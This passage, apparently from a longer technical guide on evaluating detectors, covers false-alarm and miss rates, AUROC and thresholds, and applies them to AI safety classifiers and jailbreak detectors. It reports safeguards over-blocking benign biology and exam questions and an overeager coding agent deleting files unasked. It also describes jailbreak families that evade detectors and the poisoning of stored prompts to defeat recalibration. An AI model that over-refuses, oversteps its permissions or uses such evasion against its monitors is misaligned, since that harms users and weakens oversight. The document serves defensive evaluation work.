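It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Let X be the truth about an event, attack or benign. Before anyone looks at the detector, the uncertainty about X is

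H(X) = −b × log₂(b) − (1 − b) × log₂(1 − b)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. An event on the hypothetical network has only about 0.0015 bits, because it is almost certainly benign. Let Y be the detector's output, alarm or no alarm, and let H(X|Y) be the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. The difference, H(X) − H(X|Y), is the mutual information I(X;Y). Intrusion detection capability is the share of the original uncertainty that the detector removes:

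C_ID = I(X;Y) / H(X)

A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector whose alarms are unrelated to attacks scores 0. Detector A scores about 0.57 on the network, and detector B scores about 0.49.

When attacks are rare, C_ID responds much more to false alarms than to misses. In an example from Gu and colleagues with a base rate of 0.00001, a detector with a false-alarm rate and a miss rate of 0.1 each has a C_ID of 0.1405. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 raises C_ID to 0.3053, but cutting the miss rate to 0.01 instead raises it only to 0.1778.

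Cárdenas and Baras pointed out that this measure has prices in it after all. Maximising C_ID at a given base rate is the same as minimising an expected cost in which each outcome has the price −log P(truth | output). An outcome is expensive if the detector's output made it look unlikely. For detectors A and B, the implicit prices in bits are:

| Outcome | With detector A | With detector B |
|---|---|---|
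| Missed attack | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| False alarm | 0.12 | 1.14 |
| Detected attack | 3.6 | 0.87 |

The penalties implied by C_ID depend on the base rate and on the detector's own error rates. A false alarm from B counts about nine times as much as one from A, because A's alarms are usually false and another false one is unsurprising. For the same reason, a real attack that A correctly detects carries a larger penalty than a false alarm. No owner would choose these penalties. For an owner who considers a miss as bad as 20 false alarms, B is the better detector, yet A has the higher C_ID.

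Gu and colleagues described C_ID as a complement to cost analysis, not a replacement, mainly for cases with no clear risk model, which seems fair. But subjective estimates are less of a problem than they first appear, because choosing between two detectors requires only a rough idea of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. An owner who cannot say whether a miss is 200 or 2,000 times as bad should still choose A. Subjectivity does real harm only when the plausible range includes 32 to 1, where the detectors tie. In that case, it would be more honest to report the tie than to obscure it with a measure that applies its own weights to the two errors.

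### When the attacker chooses the base rate

Calculating expected cost also requires a base rate, which attackers control by choosing how often to attack. Cárdenas and Baras modeled this as a game in which an operator with a poor detector, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 and a detection rate of 0.75, decides whether to investigate each event. Both kinds of error count equally, so the expected cost is the probability of an error. The attacker knows the operator's strategy and chooses the base rate b that maximizes this probability, but cannot change the detector's error rates.

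The operator has four simple strategies:

| Strategy | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Never investigate | b |
| Investigate only if there is an alarm | 0.5 − 0.25b |
| Investigate only if there is no alarm | 0.5 + 0.25b |
| Always investigate | 1 − b |

An operator who never investigates is always wrong if every event is an attack. An operator who follows the alarms is wrong half the time if no event is an attack, because half of all benign events set off an alarm.

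The solution is to mix two strategies at random. If the operator never investigates with probability 1/5 and follows the alarms with probability 4/5, the probability of an error is

1/5 × b + 4/5 × (0.5 − 0.25b) = 0.2b + 0.4 − 0.2b = 2/5

The base rate has cancelled out, so the attacker cannot raise the error above 2/5. In practice, the operator follows the alarms but ignores one in five of them at random. The operator cannot guarantee a lower error, because at a base rate of 2/5, never investigating and following the alarms both have an error probability of 2/5, and the other two strategies have 3/5. Without a detector, the best guarantee would be 1/2, from tossing a coin, so even this very poor detector helps.

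The guarantee's usefulness depends on how realistic the game is. The attacker in this game benefits as much from wasting the operator's time as from evading detection, whereas many real attackers care only about evading detection. Cárdenas and Baras distinguish these two kinds of attacker and choose the first for this example.

The game also lets the attacker choose any base rate at no cost. With detector A and a price ratio of 100, the same method gives a worst-case base rate of about 9%, or roughly 90,000 attacks a day. The operator would then have to investigate every event about 91% of the time, with a guaranteed cost limit of about $9 million a day, compared with an expected cost of $20,000 at the usual base rate. Because attacks aren't free, few owners would pay for protection against that many. It is more practical to base a decision on a limited range of base rates, such as those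 on a cost curve.

### An evaluator tuned to avoid misses

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) shows how a reasonable preference between errors can distort a measurement. The benchmark tested how well eight AI models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Each model received 264 hazardous requests, first in plain form and then rewritten as jailbreaks. An automated evaluator built from language models labelled each response as violating or not violating a safety standard.

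The evaluator is itself a classifier, with violating responses as its equivalent of attacks. Maple and colleagues considered misses the more dangerous error and tuned the evaluator to keep them low, which tends to increase false alarms. It judged 16.4% of violating responses to be safe, a detection rate of 83.6%, and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as violating, which is its false-alarm rate. If 37.9% were instead the share of flagged responses that were safe, the evaluator would be far more reliable.

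Suppose that 10% of a model's responses are truly unsafe. The evaluator would flag

0.10 × 0.836 + 0.90 × 0.379 = 0.425

so the model would appear to be unsafe about 42% of the time. Four in five of the flagged responses would be harmless. A filter that blocks dangerous text might justify that many false alarms, if a miss were bad enough. But the benchmark uses the evaluator to count unsafe responses, and an accurate count needs the two kinds of error to cancel out. With the same miss rate and a true unsafe rate of 10%, that would take a false-alarm rate of about 1.8%.

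Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise and rely mainly on relative grades. They divide each model's rate of violating responses by that of a fixed reference model, because they expect errors common to all models to partly cancel out. They add that the evaluator's errors may vary between models and kinds of attack, and so may not cancel evenly.

Even if the errors were the same for every model, dividing a model's unsafe rate by the reference model's would not remove them. A model with a true unsafe rate of 20% would have a measured rate of 47%. Compared with a reference model at 10%, it would look 1.1 times as unsafe when it is twice as unsafe. The lowest grade, "Poor", requires a rate at least three times the reference model's. No model could receive it with these error rates, because measured rates could only range from 37.9% to 83.6%. Subtraction works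 better for the benchmark's other main result, the Resilience Gap, which is the increase in unsafe responses under attack. The constant part of the error cancels, although a true increase of ten percentage points would still appear as only 4.6.

The benchmark's results show that the published error rates cannot apply to the whole test. The evaluator flagged 11.08% of responses to plain requests and 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks. With the published false-alarm rate of 37.9%, it would have flagged at least 37.9% in both cases, however safe the models were. The error rates come from human-labelled responses, and the initial set of 859 drew on only 15 requests, ten attacks and 12 models. That set may have contained a larger share of hard-to-judge responses than the full test. Maple and colleagues also used it to choose the evaluator, which would normally make the error rates look too low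 rather than too high. If the miss rate of 16.4% held for the full test but the false-alarm rate did not, the true unsafe rate under attack could be anywhere from zero to about 22%.

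## Detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate

Calculating expected cost requires a cost for each type of error and an estimate of the base rate. Many operators have neither, but they know how many false alarms they can handle. A team that sees a million benign events a day and can investigate 1,000 false alarms a day needs a false-alarm rate of 0.1% or lower. It can then compare detectors by the share of attacks they catch at that rate. Axelsson's requirement of a 0.7 detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.00001 has this form.

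The right false-alarm rate depends on the volume of inputs. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector of malicious Python packages that runs at two settings. On PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% meant 2.18 false alarms and 2.48 correct alarms a day. A software company that tracked only 584 packages could use a much looser threshold, with an expected false-alarm rate of 10%, and still had only 1.24 false alarms a day.

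### What AUROC averages

An ROC curve shows every operating point a classifier can reach. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is above every score and the classifier raises no alarms. As the operator lowers the threshold, the curve moves one step up for each attack whose score the threshold passes and one step right for each benign input. It ends in the top right corner, where every input sets off an alarm. Scores unrelated to whether an input is an attack produce a diagonal line.

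AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. It is also the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input. The two are equal because using a random benign input's score as the threshold makes every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, and the chance that a random attack scores above that threshold is the detection rate at that false-alarm rate.

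AUROC depends on neither the base rate nor the threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing classifiers. The trouble is the equal weighting. Suppose that benign scores and attack scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the average attack scores 2.33 standard deviations higher than the average benign input. The AUROC is Φ(2.33 / √2) = 0.95, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With the threshold z standard deviations above the benign average, the detection rate is Φ(2.33 − z). On the hypothetical network, this gives:

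| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 100,000 | 85% |
| 5% | about 50,000 | 75% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 50% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 22% |
| 0.005% | about 50 | 6% |

About 93% of this classifier's AUROC comes from false-alarm rates above 10%, which are too high to use on this network. Rates below 1% contribute about 0.4%, so if the classifier detected nothing at those rates, its AUROC would fall only from 0.950 to 0.946.

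Detectors A and B each have a single operating point. By convention, the ROC curve of such a detector is two straight lines that join this point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). An owner can reach the points on the lower line by ignoring some alarms at random.

| | AUROC | Detection at 0.1% | Detection at 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.95 | 90% | 4.5% |
| Detector B | 0.80 | 60% | 60% |
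| Classifier with normal scores | 0.95 | 22% | 6% |

A has the same AUROC as the classifier with normal scores but detects four times as many attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. B has by far the lowest AUROC but is the only one of the three worth having if the owner can handle only 50 false alarms a day. To get down to 50, A's owner would have to ignore 19 out of every 20 alarms.

### Detection at a stated rate, and partial AUROC

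An influential argument for reporting detection at a fixed, low false-alarm rate comes from privacy research. In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Here the attacker runs the classifier, and a false alarm is a record wrongly classified as training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini et al., 2021) objected that earlier papers had reported results at false-alarm rates equivalent to 3% to 40%, too high to matter in practice. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, one known attack identified 0% of the training records, which is worse than random guessing.

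Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the detection rate at a false-alarm rate such as 0.1% or 0.001%, together with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes. Linear axes fit all false-alarm rates below 1% into one hundredth of the graph's width, whereas a logarithmic axis gives the step from 0.01% to 0.1% as much width as the step from 10% to 100%.

Their convention has lasted. *LeakBoost* (2026), a more recent paper on membership inference, treats detection at low false-alarm rates as a primary measure and AUROC as a supplement. Its other primary measure is partial AUROC, the area under the curve up to a chosen false-alarm rate. Dividing this area by the chosen rate gives the average detection rate over the range. Up to 1%, the average is 86% for detector A, 60% for B and 37.5% for the classifier with normal scores. (Some software, including the scikit-learn library, rescales the area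 so that random guessing scores 0.5. The 37.5% then becomes 0.69, so a paper should state which version it uses.)

*LeakBoost* argues that partial AUROC is more stable than other measures. This is plausible, since the detection rate at a single strict threshold can depend on a few benign scores. But partial AUROC has the same fault as full AUROC on a smaller scale. Nine tenths of the range up to 1% lies above 0.1%, so A scores well above B, and B's large advantage at 0.005% barely affects the result. An owner who knows what false-alarm rate they can tolerate should ask for the detection rate at that false-alarm rate.

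### Setting the threshold

To get a false-alarm rate of 1%, an operator scores a collection of benign inputs and sets the threshold so that only the top 1% of scores reach it. This requires no examples of attacks. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) gives the general rule that a threshold at the 1 − α quantile of the benign scores has a false-alarm rate of α.

The rule is exact only if the operator knows the full distribution of benign scores. With a sample of 1,000 benign inputs, the 1% threshold is the tenth-highest score, so it depends on only ten inputs. In 95% of cases, chance alone will put the true false-alarm rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 5,000 inputs, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

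Errors can be much larger when the benign inputs in use differ from those used to set the threshold, as may happen when a developer sets it on curated prompts and then applies it to real users. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers that screen an AI model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. The false-alarm rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26.05% on the much harder chemistry questions from GPQA.

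*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) also found that false alarms depend on how difficult the benign inputs are. Its results imply that one text classifier's false-alarm rate was 65 percentage points higher on deliberately difficult benign prompts than on ordinary ones, and another's was nine points higher. When the same kinds of prompt arrived as images, neither classifier blocked any of the 200 benign prompts or the 100 harmful ones, because the classifiers never received the images. A low false-alarm rate can therefore be misleading unless the detection rate is reported with it.

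The actual false-alarm rate can also be lower than expected. *One Detector Fits All* reports 97.12% accuracy at the company that tracked 584 packages. That company suffered no attacks during the trial, so every error was a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate was 2.88% rather than the expected 10%.

It is sensible to test a threshold on different data from the data used to set it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. The researchers chose each threshold to minimise a weighted sum of errors, with the most weight on false alarms on unrelated benign prompts. They then tested the probes on inputs absent from both training and validation, including very long ones, and found that one existing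 design raised too many false alarms on long inputs. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini.

### When the monitored model changes

Another weakness of a probe is that its scores can change even if users send the same prompts. If the developer replaces the language model with a new version, the probe reads activations that it was not trained on. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured what happens to the false-alarm rate if nobody adjusts the probe or its threshold.

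They studied 16 updates of public language models with up to nine billion parameters, testing two of the updates on two datasets, for 18 cases in total. For each case, they trained a probe on the old model using 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful. They set the probe's threshold so that at most 1% of a separate set of benign prompts reached it. Then they ran test prompts through the old and new models without changing the probe or threshold. Because the result depends on which benign prompts set the threshold, they averaged the results over 1,000 splits between threshold-setting and test prompts.

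The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine cases, most of which replaced a base model with its instruction-tuned version. In the other nine, mostly updates to models that already followed instructions, it at least doubled in two cases and fell by about 95% in one. The largest rise was in the update of Mistral-7B v0.1 to its instruction-tuned version, from 1.01% to 15.12%, or 15 times the target. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911 in that case, and it changed no more than that in any other.

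For example, suppose the classifier with normal scores has a threshold that gives a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 50%. If an update adds one standard deviation to every score, the false-alarm rate rises to 9.2% and the detection rate to 84%. If the update subtracts one standard deviation instead, the rates fall to 0.04% and 16%. The AUROC stays at 0.95 in both cases because neither update changes the order of the scores.

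Detection changed in both directions in the experiment. In the Mistral case where the false-alarm rate rose to 15 times its target, detection also rose, from 40% to 79%. In the update from one instruction-tuned Mistral model to the next, the false-alarm rate collapsed and detection fell from 74% to 37%. The AUROC only went from 0.978 to 0.973 in that update, so an operator who watched nothing else would not have known that the probe now missed most harmful prompts.

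Shire and Kim also tested a check that raises a warning if AUROC falls by 0.05 or more, or ends up below 0.70. It raised no warnings in any of the 18 cases. They then applied it to probes at many layers of the models in the first nine cases, where it caught only 1.9% of the probes whose false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved. Another check, which runs the stored benign prompts through the new model and counts the alarms, caught 94% of these probes and correctly cleared 89% of the others.

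The threshold can be reset using the new model's scores on the same stored prompts. In the first nine cases, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target. Resetting the threshold does not guarantee the old detection rate, and the stored prompts must be protected from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 stored benign prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts. Those ten prompts used up the 1% of false alarms allowed, so the threshold was set above the score of every remaining benign prompt.

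It is less clear how often this happens in real deployments. In the first nine cases, Shire and Kim fed prompts to instruction-tuned models as raw text, without the chat format they expect, and had not chosen the updates by a rule fixed in advance. The other nine cases mostly avoid both problems, so three failures in nine is probably the better guide. Even in those nine, the direction of the change depended on the method. In a variant that read the activations differently, no false-alarm rate doubled, and two rates fell by half that had not done so before. Shire and Kim make no claim about any deployed system, but re-scoring a few thousand stored prompts after each update takes so little computation that operators have little reason to skip it.

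### How much data a low rate needs

False alarms are rare events in a good classifier, so measuring their rate takes many benign inputs. Suppose a classifier raises no alarm on n benign inputs. If its true false-alarm rate is f, the probability of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

f ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With any higher rate, there would have been at least one alarm more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound.

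Detector A's rate of 0.1% would therefore take 3,000 alarm-free inputs to support, B's 0.005% would take 60,000, and Axelsson's 0.00001 would take 300,000. These numbers are optimistic because they assume no alarms occur. A classifier with a true rate of exactly 0.00001 would raise three alarms on average in 300,000 inputs and would raise none only 5% of the time, so a classifier would need a much lower true rate to pass the test reliably.

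A false-alarm rate estimated from only a few alarms is imprecise. Five false alarms on 500 benign inputs give an estimated rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 2.3%. On the hypothetical network, that range corresponds to 3,000 to 23,000 false alarms a day. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026), a paper on automatically writing rules for security monitoring software, gives 2 false alarms on 26 benign prompts, or 7.7%, as its operational figure. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.9% to 25%.

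That paper also reports false-alarm figures of 0%, 0.5% and 15% for the same system. It explains that some are shares of individual checks, each applying one rule to one line of a log, while others are shares of prompts, where a prompt counts as a false alarm if any rule fires. If 20 rules each fire wrongly on 0.5% of prompts, up to 10% of prompts could set off a false alarm.

The 3/n bound also assumes that the inputs are independent and resemble future ones. A hundred thousand near-identical log entries from one machine provide far less evidence than the same number of independent entries. Labeling errors also matter at such low rates. If one in 10,000 inputs labeled benign is actually an attack, a detector that catches all of these attacks will appear to have a false-alarm rate of at least 0.01%, ten times Axelsson's limit.

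### Rates that AI developers report

Large AI services have enough traffic to measure very low rates, and some developers publish their figures. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, they ran their newest system in a shadow deployment, where a classifier judges live traffic without affecting it. The system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sharma and colleagues' 2025 system had a refusal rate of 0.38% on live traffic.

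These figures are shares of all queries, including any real attacks, so they are not quite false-alarm rates. Since nearly all queries are presumably benign, the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.05% and could be well below that. For example, detector B on the hypothetical network flags 0.011% of events but has a false-alarm rate of 0.005%, because more than half of its alarms are real.

Cunningham and colleagues also compare target and realised rates. They set the thresholds of two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On live traffic, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

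The paper measures detection by how often hired testers got past the classifiers. They found one serious weakness in the newest system in about 198,000 attempts, and five in its predecessor in 569,000. That is 0.005 per thousand attempts for the newest system and 0.009 for its predecessor. But if the attempts were independent, these results would be compatible with true rates from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand for the newest system and 0.003 to 0.021 for its predecessor. The counts are too small to show that the newest system is harder to break.

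Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* covers a different kind of classifier. Claude Code is a programming agent, and auto mode replaces the user's approval of its actions with an automatic check. The "attacks" are mostly dangerous actions by an overeager agent, such as deleting files it was not asked to delete. A fast first stage flags 8.5% of benign actions, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever was flagged, which reduces the false-alarm rate to 0.4%, measured on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. Because the second stage can only cancel alarms, it also raises the miss rate on real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%.

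The 0.4% error rate is more precise than the 17% rate. It comes from 10,000 actions and is accurate to within about 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. The 17% comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could be between about 8% and 30%.

The 0.4% is also a rate per action, whereas users experience whole sessions. If false alarms were independent, a session with 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of at least one. Anthropic designed the system with this in mind. A blocked agent usually finds another way to proceed, so most false alarms only cause a retry. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of one customer's sessions include a blocked action, counting both correct and mistaken blocks. It also reports that auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, or 89%, while human testers stopped 143. It gives no new false-alarm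 rate, so the 89% could reflect a better classifier, a stricter threshold or an easier test.

Some published false-positive figures are shares of alerts rather than of benign inputs, so they are not false-alarm rates. *ADR* (2026), which describes a detector that monitors AI agents inside a company, reports that 49% of the alerts human reviewers received were false positives. Another 17% were benign triggers, mostly tests by the company's own security teams, and 34% were real problems.

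Developers may also deliberately accept a high false-alarm rate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in the classifiers that guard its Fable 5 model against misuse for cyberattacks. The classifiers block requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. A new version blocked a recently reported bypass in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The announcement does not quantify the increase.

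Anthropic launched the same model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier diverted about 85% fewer queries in the company's tests. That percentage cannot be converted into a false-alarm rate without the number of benign biology queries before and after the retraining.

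An average false-alarm rate over all traffic can also hide a very high rate for some users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers. This implies that its safeguards blocked about 40% of the questions. If such questions made up one in 10,000 of a service's queries, blocking 40% of them would add only 0.004 percentage points to its overall refusal rate.

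## Results for the worst-detected kind of attack

Like an average false-alarm rate, an average detection rate can hide weak spots, and attackers can exploit them by copying attacks that get through.

### The worst-family detection rate

An attack family is a group of attacks built in the same way, such as phishing emails from one template or harmful requests translated into Zulu. Suppose that the hypothetical network's 100 daily attacks consist of 80 from family X and 20 from family Y:

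| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Family X (80 attacks) | 80 caught (100%) | 46 caught (57.5%) |
| Family Y (20 attacks) | 10 caught (50%) | 14 caught (70%) |
| All 100 attacks | 90 caught (90%) | 60 caught (60%) |
| Worst family | 50% | 57.5% |

The worst-family detection rate is the lowest detection rate among the families in a test. If family k makes up a share w_k of all attacks and the classifier detects a share d_k of that family, then:

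average detection rate = w₁ × d₁ + w₂ × d₂ + …

worst-family detection rate = min(d₁, d₂, …)

The shares add up to 1, so the average can't fall below the minimum, whatever mix the attackers choose. If they send only the worst-detected family, the average equals the minimum. A's average is 30 points higher than B's, but B has the higher minimum.

At the earlier costs of $10 per false alarm and $1,000 per missed attack, A's errors cost about $20,000 a day and B's about $40,500. If all 100 attacks came from family Y, A would miss 50 and cost about $60,000, while B would miss 30 and cost about $30,500. If each detector faced only its own worst-detected family, B would still cost less, at about $43,000 compared with $60,000 for A.

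B becomes the cheaper detector once family Y makes up more than about 53% of attacks, so the owner only needs to judge whether Y could grow from a fifth of attacks to more than half. Someone who sends millions of identical emails and never checks which ones arrive may never switch to Y. An intruder who wants to get into one particular network will keep trying until something works, so a detector's average performance is a poor guide to how well it will stop that intruder.

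### A precedent from fingerprint scanners

Testers of biometric systems faced this problem before testers of AI filters did. A fingerprint scanner needs a detector for fake fingers, which attackers can make from many materials. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), usually cited as ISO/IEC 30107-3, sets out how to test such detectors. Its equivalent of an attack family is a "species", a class of fakes that share a production method.

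The standard defines a separate miss rate for each species, or kind of attack. Its summary figure is the highest of these rates among species within a given attack potential, a measure of the attacker's knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. This figure equals one minus the worst-family detection rate, taken over the families that a certain class of attacker could use. The attack potential limits how capable an attacker the tester has to consider.

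The introduction to ISO/IEC's standard on biometric presentation attack detection compares two systems on ten species, or kinds, of fake, with an equal number of attacks from each. The first system detects every fake from nine species and none from the tenth, for an average of 90%. The second detects 85% of the fakes from each species. ISO/IEC considers the first system less secure because anyone who learns of the tenth species can defeat it every time. The first would be better only if something prevented attackers from using that species. This example was already in the standard's first edition, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2017).

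The same reversal occurs with real classifiers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested classifiers that try to stop an AI-controlled robot from carrying out dangerous instructions in a simulated home. They attacked each one with five jailbreak methods, using about 300 unsafe instructions per method. One classifier, EMBGuard, can check either the user's instruction or the plan that the robot's AI model makes from it. With text input only, the results were:

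| EMBGuard checks | Average detection rate | Worst of the five methods |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | 66.9% | 35.4% |
| The plan | 62.0% | 56.6% |

EMBGuard scores five points higher on average when it checks the instruction rather than the plan, but its worst result is 21 points lower. Instruction checks did worst against RoboPAIR, which uses a language model to refine the instruction over several rounds. Plan checks caught 65.4% of RoboPAIR attacks, 30 points more than instruction checks, and did worst against a method that rewrites the instruction in harmless-sounding words. In simulation, the robot completed the dangerous task in about 20% of attacks on average with either version, but the most harmful method against each version succeeded in 35% of attacks when EMBGuard checked instructions and 23% when it checked plans.

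### Twelve jailbreak families

The most detailed evidence on this problem comes from Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*. They tested five jailbreak detectors on four language models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. Four of the detectors read signals inside the language model:

- MTK compares the model's internal representation of a prompt with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious.
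- GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients, which show how the model's parameters would change if it trained on that prompt, with those of safe and unsafe examples.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs in the model's hidden states that it is inclined to refuse.
- A linear probe learns to separate MTK's malicious reference prompts from its benign ones.

The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, ignores the model's internals and flags text that contains improbable sequences of words.

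The twelve attack families came with MTK's public release. They include translations into Zulu, prompts that a second language model refines by trial and error, and SAA, which wraps a request in a fixed template and adds a string of odd characters at the end.

#### False alarms on real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users, MTK's false-alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. On WildChat, another collection of real prompts, the rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model.

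A threshold based on only 200 prompts is imprecise, but chance alone would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9%. The small sample also does not explain the gap between the collections, since equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts gave MTK a lower false-alarm rate. MTK's benign references include Dolly prompts, so it scores other Dolly prompts as especially harmless, which makes the threshold too low for prompts from other sources.

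Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought MTK's false-alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also cut the average detection rate over the twelve families from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Much of the earlier success had depended on a threshold that raised too many false alarms.

#### Detection by family

The averages conceal much worse results for single families. With the thresholds set on real users' prompts, MTK's results were:

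| Language model | Mean AUROC | Mean detection rate | Worst family | Detection rate for that family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.935 | 57.0% | Zulu | 3.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.962 | 74.2% | SAA | 0.2% |
| Mistral | 0.943 | 60.8% | AutoDAN | 10.8% |
| Vicuna | 0.912 | 55.4% | SAA | 2.6% |

MTK has both its highest average and its lowest worst-family rate on Llama-3, where it caught one SAA prompt in 500. Yet its AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.918, which most readers would consider good.

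Both figures can be true if a family's scores bunch together just below the threshold. Suppose every prompt in a family scores higher than 92% of benign prompts but lower than the other 8%. The family's AUROC is 0.92, because an attack outscores a random benign prompt 92% of the time. But at any false-alarm rate below 8%, the threshold is above the whole family and the detector catches none of it. Something close to this happened with SAA on Llama-2, where detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-alarm rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. A small change in the threshold can greatly change a family's detection rate, so it is worth measuring the rate at neighbouring thresholds too.

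SAA prompts in the MTK release all share one underlying request, which could have made the family unusually uniform. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 prompts with the same construction but different requests. MTK still detected only 11.2% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. Removing the odd characters raised detection to 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, but only to 6.7% on Vicuna, so the characters had prevented detection on the two Llama models.

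Other detectors had similar gaps on different attack families. Of the 16 combinations of a model-internal detector and a language model, 11 had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but a detection rate below 20% on at least one family of 50 or more prompts. Nine still did when SAA was excluded.

With thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate, no model-internal detector had an average detection rate above 41.6% across the twelve families. In 13 of the 16 combinations, the detection rate for SAA was zero. Windowed perplexity, the simplest of the five detectors, caught every SAA prompt on three of the models because it flags strings of odd characters. But its average detection rate was at most 17.1%, since most jailbreaks read like ordinary text.

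#### Repairing one family and weakening others

A developer who finds a weak family will usually add examples of it. With MTK this means changing the reference prompts, whose effect follows from how the detector works. At each layer of the language model, MTK sorts all its reference prompts by their distance from the prompt under test. It then takes the k nearest benign references and averages their positions in the sorted list:

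average position = (k + 1) / 2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k) / k

Here m₁ is the number of malicious references closer than the nearest benign one, m₂ is the number closer than the second-nearest, and so on. If all these counts are zero, the average position is (k + 1) / 2. MTK raises an alarm when the sequence of positions across layers is unusual for a benign prompt. Replacing some of the malicious references can change the position at every layer, and therefore the verdict, even if the prompt and the language model stay the same.

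Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which were in the test. They reset the threshold to a 5% false-alarm rate each time and averaged over three sets of references:

| Language model | SAA before | SAA after | Other eleven families before | Other eleven families after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
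| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the change fully fixed SAA detection but lowered detection of the other families by six or seven points. On Mistral, it lowered detection of both SAA and the other families. As a control, the researchers replaced the same references with ordinary malicious prompts, which left SAA detection near zero on Llama-3 and Vicuna. The control also lowered the other families' average on Llama-2 to 55.5%, so the loss on that model probably has nothing to do with SAA. After any such fix, a developer needs to retest every family, because a different one may now be the worst detected.

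On Mistral, with the test prompts fixed, SAA detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which references the researchers randomly drew. On every language model, MTK's published settings ranked first or second by mean AUROC among about 50 random alternatives. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why, but they recommend reporting results over many draws.

#### Limits of the study

The attackers in this study submit published jailbreaks without trying to evade the detector. Earlier work has shown that attackers can evade detectors of this kind by altering their prompts, so a determined attacker would probably do better than these results suggest.

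In another respect, the results may overstate the danger, because Tehabsim and colleagues counted attack prompts whether or not they worked. When they checked 40 responses that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. Some of the missed prompts may therefore have failed without causing harm.

The four language models are also small and old by 2026 standards, and the researchers used their own adaptations of GradSafe on three of them and of HiddenDetect on all four. The study supports the claim that a detector with a high average can fail almost completely on one family of attacks better than it supports a ranking of these detectors or predictions about how commercial filters perform.

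### Languages and page formats

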